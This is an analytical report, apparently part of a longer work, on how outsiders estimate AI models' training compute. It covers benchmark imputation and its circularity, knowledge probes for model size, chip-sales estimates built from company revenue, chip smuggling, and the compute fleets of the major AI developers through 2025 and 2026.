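Imputed figures can't be used to study how scores depend on compute, because they are calculated by assuming that relationship. Suppose a developer finds a way to halve the compute needed for a given score, and trains a model with 1.3×10^25 FLOP that scores 65 percent on the illustrative test. Imputation puts its compute at 2.6×10^25 FLOP. A researcher who adds that figure to a plot of score against compute will see a point exactly on the old curve and conclude that efficiency hasn't changed.

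Epoch AI's database records how it made each estimate, so users can filter out the imputed ones. Zhang and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fits the GPQA Diamond scores of closed frontier models with "known compute". Few closed developers disclose compute, so these figures may themselves be estimates, and the result is independent evidence only if they were not derived from benchmark scores.

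Imputed estimates are safer to use for studying trends in compute over time. For a comparison of Chinese and other models in January 2025, Epoch AI imputed the compute of 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It considered the figures too speculative for its main dataset at the time, and including them in the comparison did not noticeably change the results. Imputed trends can still mislead, because if better methods raise benchmark scores, the improvement will appear as growth in compute.

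Leaving out closed models can also bias a study. A discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an online analysis of efficiency gains, gives the example of o1, which would have been the first model in Grok 3's performance tier and plausibly used less compute. Because the analysis had no compute estimate for o1, it used Grok 3 as the starting point for that tier, which may have made later progress look faster than it was.

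*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study involving Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, avoids the circularity by putting models on a common capability scale without assuming how capability depends on compute. Researchers can then compare models' scores on that scale with compute figures based on hardware or model size.

### What remains useful in 2026

Benchmark imputation is now of little use for frontier models, because most of them are reasoning models and many older benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish between them. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks*, a newsletter Epoch AI listed in May 2026, Greg Burnham argued that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one familiar feature, such as short tasks or easy grading. Longer tasks would make imputation harder still, because scores on them also depend on the tools and time a model gets.

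*A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, to show that scores near the ceiling measure capability less precisely. When the model converts scores into points on Epoch AI's capability index, the uncertainty is 0.75 points at a score of 50 percent and 4 points at 95 percent. A compute estimate based on capability would include this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty about efficiency.

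The relation between training compute and score has been more stable for tests of knowledge than for tests of mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, curves fitted to one period still predicted these scores well in the next, but on MATH Level 5 the scores at a given level of compute kept rising. The best models with 13 billion parameters can now reach about 94 percent on MATH Level 5 but only 52 percent on MMLU-Pro.

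Curves like these can give a rough lower limit on a model's training compute. At 10^24 FLOP, the top 2 percent of models score above about 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, so a model that scores well above that probably took more compute. This limit is far too low to help much in estimating a frontier model's compute, and it could be wrong for an unusually efficient developer.

Some researchers now use a model's knowledge to estimate its size instead. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026), who works at the company Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions about facts from well known to very obscure. A model can't deduce the year an obscure journal was founded, so it has to have stored the fact in its parameters. Li fitted a line of accuracy against the logarithm of parameter count for 93 open-weight models, and accuracy rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. When Li estimated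 each model's size from a line fitted to the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and the 90 percent interval extended to a factor of about 3.2 in either direction.

The relationship also barely changed between 2023 and 2026, so old reference models remain useful. Thinking before answering raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average, enough to make a model look 1.4 times larger, but the gain was sometimes much greater. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, which would make it look about 12 times larger.

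Refusals, by contrast, lower the estimates. Li's estimate falls from 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 to 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, similarly tests how well models have memorised popular texts, which also gives lower limits on size.

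Neither method gives training compute directly. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token uses the number of active parameters, while Li's test tracks total parameters more closely. Li estimates that GPT-5 with thinking has about 2 trillion total parameters, with a range from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. A model of that size could use 150 billion parameters for each token, but an outsider would still have to guess that number and the amount of training data.

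## Estimating how many AI chips are sold

Only a few companies design AI chips in large numbers, and most of them publish their revenue. Outsiders can therefore estimate how many chips exist worldwide, even though they have traced less than half of the world's AI computing power to specific data centres. The total number of chips limits how much training all developers combined can do, and it is the starting point for estimating how many each developer has.

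Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database has quarterly estimates since 2022. Most have a 90 percent interval that extends a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The Nvidia estimates are the most reliable. They also matter most, because Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of the total computing power.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Every quarter, Nvidia reports how much its data centre division earned from computing products, separately from networking equipment. Epoch AI divides this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they announce results. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price:

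number of chips = computing revenue × model's share × hardware share ÷ price per chip

The hardware share is 95 to 99 percent, because the revenue includes a little software and cloud computing.

The quarter that ended on 26 January 2025 is a good example because the revenue split is unusually clear. Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwell, the generation of chips that includes the B200 and B300. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip. With the middle of both ranges, the calculation is:

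- $11 billion × 0.97 = $10.7 billion of hardware revenue
- $10.7 billion ÷ $37,200 = about 287,000 chips

About 71 percent of that quarter fell in 2024. If Nvidia sold chips at a constant rate, it sold about 205,000 Blackwells by the end of December. Epoch AI's table gives 201,000 for the last calendar quarter of 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 172,000 to 235,000. The interval comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and calculates the number of chips.

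Price is the weakest input in this estimate. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Analysts' price estimates for a full rack of 72 chips work out to $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but a rack also contains networking equipment, which Nvidia counts separately. Based on these figures, Epoch AI thought the price was probably $35,000 to $40,000, and it calls its wider range "somewhat unprincipled".

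The revenue split is also uncertain in other quarters. Nvidia said only that the B300 had brought in "tens of billions" of dollars by July 2025, which Epoch AI took to mean perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. Epoch AI also sets sales of the L40, a cheaper data centre chip, to zero, so its model counts any L40 revenue as revenue from other chips.

### Checking the count against Nvidia's own figures

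Huang has disclosed that Nvidia shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, excluding sales to China. His slide gave 6 million for Blackwell because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. The comparison with Epoch AI's model is:

| Generation | Nvidia's figure | Model's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
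| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | 8 percent too high |
| Blackwell | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | 15 percent too low |
| Both | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | 2 percent too low |

The total is nearly exact partly by luck, because the two errors cancel out. They cancel less well when the total is measured in H100-equivalents, since a Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. By that measure, the model's total is about 7 percent too low.

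The Hopper figure also looks more accurate than it is, because two differences from Huang's figures partly cancel out. Huang said that Nvidia earned $100 billion from those 4 million chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of the revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, which is 5 million chips at Huang's average price. Its estimate is only 4.3 million because it also uses higher prices, averaging a little under $30,000.

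If the extra $26 billion came from Blackwell, the model's Blackwell count would rise to about 3.2 million, much closer to Nvidia's figure. But Huang may have rounded the $100 billion heavily, and Epoch AI considers Nvidia's comments on the split between generations fairly specific. The Blackwell prices in Epoch AI's model may instead be too high.

A coding error further weakens the agreement on Hopper as evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, researchers found in January 2026 that the code used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered the estimated number of chips. Correcting the error pushed the estimate of H100 and H200 shipments above the number Nvidia had disclosed. The researchers then raised their price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative total ended up almost unchanged.

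Raising the prices was reasonable, because Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped and outsiders know little about average prices. But after researchers adjust a model to fit a disclosure, its agreement with that disclosure no longer tests the method. The wrong prices had also produced a plausible total before the correction, so the total did not reveal the error. Nor can a single cumulative figure show whether the model assigns the right number of chips to each quarter. The Blackwell comparison is a better test, because Epoch AI did not adjust the model to close that gap. The 15 percent error is small for an estimate of this kind.

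### Google's TPUs

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Google's supplier, Broadcom. In 2025, Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors, of which roughly 65 percent, or $13 billion, came from custom AI chips. Google probably accounted for about 90 percent of that, or $12 billion. The growth in Google's capital spending suggests a similar figure.

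TPUs have no market price, so Epoch AI adds up what each one costs to make, including the silicon, memory, packaging and circuit board. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price to Google = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPU v7, the generation that entered production in 2025, costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. Assuming a margin of 50 to 65 percent, the median estimate of its price is about $12,000. Two outside estimates are close to this, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same revenue would mean 50 percent more chips were sold.

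The mix of TPU generations can matter even more. In January 2026, after experts commented on the model, Epoch AI revised it to assume that Google switches to new generations faster. This raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5 percent but their total computing power by 36 percent.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the roughly 800,000 TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 2 million H100s. For the same quarter of 2025, the January edition of its table lists 781,000 TPUs, equivalent to 796,000 H100s. On these figures, the computing power shipped grew 2.5-fold in a year while the number of chips barely changed.

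Broadcom's revenue makes the figure of 800,000 TPUs plausible. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports $16.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the three months to 2 August, of which 73 percent, or $12.2 billion, came from custom chips. At $12,000 each, 800,000 TPUs would cost $9.6 billion. The match is rough because the two quarters overlap by only about a month and newer TPUs may cost more.

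Splitting Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder. Broadcom began shipping a chip designed for OpenAI that quarter, and it expects Anthropic to become its largest customer for custom chips in 2027.

### Amazon's Trainium

The best evidence for the number of Trainium 2 chips is Amazon's statement in February 2026 that it had "1.4 million chips landed", though this may include chips that had been delivered but were not yet running. Epoch AI had earlier extrapolated the total from two Amazon data centres built for Anthropic, which it estimated held about 1 million Trainium 2 chips at the end of 2025. It assumed that these sites held 70 to 85 percent of Anthropic's Trainium 2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all that existed.

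A model with these inputs gives a total of 1.9 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's first published estimate was 2.5 million, about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Its researchers wrote in the database entries that they were "relatively confident" the total was above 2 million. In March 2026 they cut the estimate to 1.4 million, a reduction equivalent to roughly 740,000 H100s.

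The estimate for the two data centres may still have been about right. If they held 1 million of the 1.4 million chips, their share was about 71 percent, compared with 58 percent at the middle of the assumed ranges. Both assumptions were guesses about how Amazon divides its chips, and satellite images could not have corrected them.

### Huawei and the smaller designers

Huawei doesn't report its AI chip sales, so Epoch AI combines analysts' estimates, which vary widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C. The research firm Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 Ascend chips in total, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China.

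Epoch AI chose 200,000 and 600,000, close to SemiAnalysis's figures, because SemiAnalysis explained its estimate in far more detail. Together these come to 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 450,000 to 620,000. This range looks too narrow, because Bernstein's numbers come to about 390,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rates, well below the interval's lower bound.

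Cambricon's sales are easier to estimate because the annual report of this smaller Chinese designer gives the number of chips it sold in 2025, 117,436. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,000 small chips for other devices, leaving 110,000 data centre chips, each about a quarter as fast as an H100. AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary processors. It said that its AI chip revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, which gives a total for that year, but less information is available for 2025.

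The database leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and chips from companies such as Intel and Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks the missing chips together provide less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power.

### Checking sales against the supply of parts

Chip designers can't sell more chips than the supply of parts allows. An AI chip needs processor silicon, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes on round wafers. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which comes in stacks placed beside the processor. TSMC joins the two in a process called CoWoS, which also uses wafers. Epoch AI calculates how much packaging its estimated chip numbers would require:

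packaging wafers = number of chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

It makes similar calculations for silicon and memory, then compares the results with estimates of world supply. In 2025, chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accounted for about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90 percent of the HBM market by value. They accounted for only about 10 percent of advanced silicon, which phones and other computers also use, so silicon supply is a weak check on the estimates.

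The other two parts set a fairly tight upper limit. If the four designers had made 15 percent more chips than Epoch AI estimated, with the same mix of models, they would have needed all of TSMC's packaging capacity, leaving none for other designers. However, that capacity is uncertain. Industry reports put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a month at the end of 2025.

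This check has to include unsold chips, because they use packaging and memory but don't appear in sales. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory when the United States restricted exports of the H20, its slower chip for China, in April 2025. Dividing that by the manufacturing cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, which matches independent reports. Reuters also reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025.

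The check isn't fully independent, because the number of chips comes from the same sales model. It is more useful when compared with analysts' own estimates of the parts each designer used. For 2024, the bank JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 packaging wafers, and Epoch AI estimated 187,000. The gap is larger for Google, with Epoch AI estimating 51,000 wafers for TPUs and JP Morgan estimating 70,000 for Broadcom, some of which may have gone to other customers' chips. Agreement with SemiWiki, an industry website, is weaker evidence because Epoch AI also used SemiWiki's reports to estimate packaging capacity.

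In the last quarter of 2024, the four designers' share left more than a third of the HBM supply, worth about $2.65 billion, unaccounted for. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before new American restrictions. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped them 7 million stacks in December alone, worth perhaps $1.3 to $1.7 billion, which would explain much of the gap.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* recommends trusting annual figures over quarterly ones. TSMC typically packages a chip about eight weeks before it is sold, so a small error in estimating that delay puts some chips in the wrong quarter but doesn't change the annual total much.

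### World totals and growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave the first published world total, more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates the figures to 8 January 2026. At full power, the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, and the servers and buildings around them would roughly double that.

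The January data included Nvidia's and Google's sales only up to about the end of October 2025. Epoch AI's documentation now gives a cumulative total of about 20 million chips, of which more than 10 million were sold in 2025. This is a count of chips delivered, so it includes some that were not yet running. It also includes chips that owners have retired, but these add little to the total because most of the chips were sold so recently.

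The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when the H100 arrived, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July 2026.

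The cumulative stock of chips can grow at a different rate than annual sales. If 10 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were sold in 2025, the stock doubled that year. If designers sell 2.5 times as much in 2026, they will add 25 million, and the stock will reach 45 million, or 2.25 times its size a year earlier. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, slightly faster than in this example.

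The two rates are easy to confuse. For an earlier page, Epoch AI's researchers fitted a trend to quarterly sales and found growth of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but they described it as growth in "total available computing capacity". That rate is also higher than the current one because it includes the 2023 surge.

H100-equivalents compare chips only by their rated peak speed. According to Epoch AI, the comparison is most accurate for training, which usually depends more on how fast a chip calculates than on how fast it moves data. But the world total is a very loose upper limit on the compute of any one training run. Twenty million H100s running for 90 days at 40 percent utilization could perform about 1.2×10^29 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, roughly 250 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

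### Smuggled chips

Smuggling barely affects the world total, because Nvidia sold the chips before anyone diverted them. But records can then list a chip under the wrong country and the wrong owner. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock but a third of China's.

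The estimate of smuggled chips combines two approaches. The first starts with the about 280,000 H100-equivalents described as diverted or missing in court cases and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, giving 700,000. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumes is about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

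Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

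## Estimating which developer uses the chips

Sales data show roughly how many AI chips exist, but a developer can only train on chips it has access to. A chip counts as sold once its maker has delivered it, often to a company that assembles servers, and booked the revenue. The chip's owner is usually a large cloud provider, and most frontier developers rent. The user is the developer that runs research, training or customer requests on the chip.

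Chips also take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were working if installation took three months, and 12 million if it took six.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership data, although they are among the biggest users. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. That is about a twentieth of its compute bill for the same months. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of its chips.

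Epoch AI divides up Nvidia's chips by starting from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. It splits that half using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. For 2025 it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue from 11 to about 13 percent, because 11 percent would have meant that Meta was spending a smaller part of its fast-growing budget on Nvidia than before. It assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon.

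Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, the date of the latest figures, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the shares of Google and China. An article reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's totals for the other four companies, and the shares below for those four are their totals divided by an assumed world total of 20 million.

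| Owner | H100e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25 percent |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17 percent |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 12 percent |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11 percent |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5 percent |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 million | just over 5 percent |

The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

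### OpenAI

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total power capacity over time. It reported 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and an estimated 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI takes these figures to mean IT power and converts them into a number of chips.

OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so the chips it adds each year stay in its fleet. Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions had the same mix of chip models as Nvidia's sales half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. Nvidia began selling the more efficient Blackwells only around the end of 2024, so with a longer delay, fewer of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 would be Blackwells.

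A simplified version of the calculation uses Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI had about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells. It also uses 1,950 MW of IT power, because Epoch AI thinks the disclosed figure is slightly more likely to be too low than too high:

- 148 × 1,453 W + 100 × 2,090 W = 424 kW for each group of 248 chips
- 148 × 1 + 100 × 2.53 = 401 H100e per group
- 1,950 MW ÷ 424 kW = about 4,600 groups
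- 4,600 × 401 = 1.84 million H100e

The full model also includes older A100s, which do less work per watt. Its median estimate is 1.74 million, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI assumes a 10 percent chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings. In that case the total would be just over 1 million, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

A second estimate comes from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These totals cover whole years, so Epoch AI converts them into a rate of spending at each year's end, then divides by the price of renting an H100e. If spending grew steadily, the rate was about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. At those rates, Epoch AI's results imply prices of about $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour.

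| Date | Estimate from power | Estimate from spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The two estimates for 2025 use almost entirely different evidence, so their agreement is reassuring, though it is partly luck that they differ by only 6 percent. For 2024, the estimate from spending is about a third higher than the estimate from power. OpenAI's spending may have risen mostly in late 2025, which would put its annual rate at the start of that year below $10.2 billion. OpenAI may also have been paying older, higher prices. An H100 rented for about $3 an hour in 2023, and at that price $10.2 billion a year pays for about 388,000 H100e, which would close the gap. Rounding could also explain a little of the gap, since the 0.6 GW figure could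 be off by 50 MW. Epoch AI uses the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions.

Nvidia's annual report gives weaker support. It says that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting computing power from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's estimated fleet equals about 13 percent of all the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

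### Anthropic

The only published figure for Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.4 GW. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, attributes it to a memo from OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that it was ahead, so it had a motive to choose a low number. It also predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026, while Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW. For 2025, Epoch AI allows for 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

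Anthropic rents Nvidia chips, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, so Nvidia's sales mix can't be used for the whole fleet. Epoch AI treats Nvidia chips and TPUs as one group because both provide around 977 H100e per megawatt. Trainium2 provides about 754, and Epoch AI assumes it took 52 percent of the power. With a median of 1,377 MW, the calculation is:

- 0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977 = 861 H100e per megawatt
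- 1,377 × 861 = 1.19 million H100e

The 90 percent interval runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million. The split between chip families has little effect on the total, which falls by 15 percent when Trainium2's share rises from 20 to 80 percent.

Data centres provide a rough minimum for Anthropic's computing capacity. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic is presumably the main or only user. Anthropic probably also uses most of a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. Epoch AI concludes that the two sites gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, before counting any Nvidia chips or TPUs. This is consistent with a total above 1 million, but also with a somewhat smaller one.

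Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or 42 percent of what OpenAI spent, but its 1.4 GW is about 75 percent of OpenAI's power.

Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in 2025, which would raise its year-end power more than its compute bill for the year. Anthropic's later filings make it possible to check this. Tom's Hardware reports compute costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports $9.9 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 382 percent, which implies $2.05 billion for the third quarter of 2025. If the 2025 total was $6.8 billion, that leaves about $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter.

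UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.35 billion for the first quarter. Anthropic was therefore spending at a rate of roughly $11.5 billion a year around the end of 2025. That is 47 percent of OpenAI's estimated rate, so late growth explains only a small part of the gap.

Cheaper chips could explain more. Epoch AI's fleet estimates imply that Anthropic was paying about $1.10 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.60. This difference is plausible, since SemiAnalysis estimates that Google's TPU v7 costs 44 percent less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. Trainium2's lower efficiency also helps explain it, because Anthropic has 75 percent as much electrical power as OpenAI but only 68 percent as much computing power.

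The memo and the cloud bill may also measure different things, or the memo may be wrong. If Anthropic paid the same price as OpenAI, its fleet was only about 820,000 H100e, just below Epoch AI's interval. The memo's figure would then be too high, even though OpenAI had a motive to understate it. Cheaper chips and late growth together are a more likely explanation, but the evidence doesn't exclude a smaller fleet.

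Epoch AI has no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so it estimates the fleet from spending alone. Dividing an annual spending rate of $3.58 billion by $1.95 per H100e-hour and by the 8,760 hours in a year gives 209,000 H100e. Anthropic's fleet therefore appears to have grown almost sixfold in 2025, but some of the apparent growth may be due to the change in method.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

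Google owned nearly three times as much computing power as OpenAI used, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares it with Google's other businesses. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute in 2025 went to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers such as Anthropic and runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. The other half supported DeepMind's research, Gemini's consumer products, advertising, search and much else.

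Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of Google's chips were installed and working, or about 3.42 million H100e. It guesses that DeepMind's work took 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the internal half:

- 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46
- 3.42 million × 0.46 = about 1.6 million H100e

The interval is wide, from 1.01 to 2.55 million, mainly because Google doesn't disclose either share. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took 40 percent of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the even split, because adding consumer use of Gemini could leave no compute for Google's other internal uses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research, which weakly suggests that DeepMind had around 1 million H100e for research alone.

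Meta's frontier laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, also has to share chips with the large AI models that choose posts and advertisements. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but the total included spending unrelated to AI. If 70 percent of the total went to AI and the core business received all of the rest, it could take 51 percent of all spending but only 30 percent of the AI spending. Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory uses about half of Meta's working chips, with a range from 33 to 80 percent, and calls its estimate "vibe-sy". Epoch AI then adds a small amount of rented compute.

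SpaceXAI's figure is much more certain because SpaceX has described its chips in detail. Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 had 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI adds about 61,000 from elsewhere to get 615,000, the figure in its launch announcement. Its methodology gives 635,000 because Epoch AI assigns a one-in-three chance that the next part of Colossus 2 was already partly running.

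| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90 percent interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 842,000 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000 to 787,000 |

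Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only these five American developers so far. Their medians for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the world's working chips if installation takes one quarter. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap, so the data don't show which had more. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more, partly because it raised about 50 percent more money in 2025.

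### Models that run on another company's cloud

Customers can use Claude through Anthropic or through a cloud company that hosts it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft both sell computing power to Anthropic and resell its models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's service, Amazon's chips run Anthropic's model, and Anthropic earns money from the request.

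Epoch AI uses each developer's accounting to decide whether to count the chips that run its models on partners' clouds. Anthropic pays for these chips and counts all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's fleet. It estimates that they made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. OpenAI didn't pay for the chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models, and before 2026 it counted only its 20 percent share of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out. Including them could increase OpenAI's fleet by as much as about 25 percent, from 1.74 to 2.2 million H100e. The comparison between the two companies is therefore slightly unfair to OpenAI.

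Adding the ownership and use figures together counts most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips twice, once under the cloud company and once under the developer. Leases between developers can cause the same error. For example, SpaceX still owns the roughly 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1, but SpaceXAI can no longer train on them because Anthropic rents the whole site.

### Developments since September 2026

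As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's most recent estimates of developers' chip fleets were for the end of 2025, but its *Leading AI companies* has newer figures for spending. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Converting that bill into a number of chips has become harder. According to The Tribune, Anthropic secured $5 billion of computing capacity through short-term commitments, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, probably Blackwells totaling about 280,000 H100e. That works out to $4.50 per H100e-hour, several times what OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have paid in 2025.

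Anthropic's $9.9 billion would pay for 2.8 to 4.1 million H100e over the quarter at $1.10 to $1.60 an hour each. If $5 billion of it went to short-term deals at $4.50 an hour, the total would be 1.9 to 2.5 million. Both ranges are illustrative, but an outsider who ignores the short-term deals could greatly overestimate the fleet.

Renting and owning chips are also becoming harder to tell apart. UA.News describes a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide the buildings and power and Anthropic leases the computing capacity for five years for $125.2 billion. Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to Anthropic, so Epoch AI expects to revisit its practice of counting every TPU as Google's.

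### From a fleet to a training run

At 40 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e could perform about 1.1×10^28 FLOP in 90 days, roughly 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. As with a single site, this is only an upper bound on the compute for a training run, because OpenAI also uses those chips to serve around a billion users and rents them in many places.

Knowing the exact size of a developer's fleet would barely narrow the estimate for one run, because the share of the fleet that the run used is much less certain. A 90-day run would take 5×10^26 FLOP if it used 5 percent of OpenAI's chips and 3×10^27 if it used 30 percent. That is a factor of six, while Epoch AI's uncertainty about the fleet's size is less than 30 percent in either direction. Fleet size also does not settle which guess about Claude Mythos is right. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^27 FLOP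 would have needed about 14 percent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 and a run of 5×10^26 about 7 percent, and both shares are plausible.

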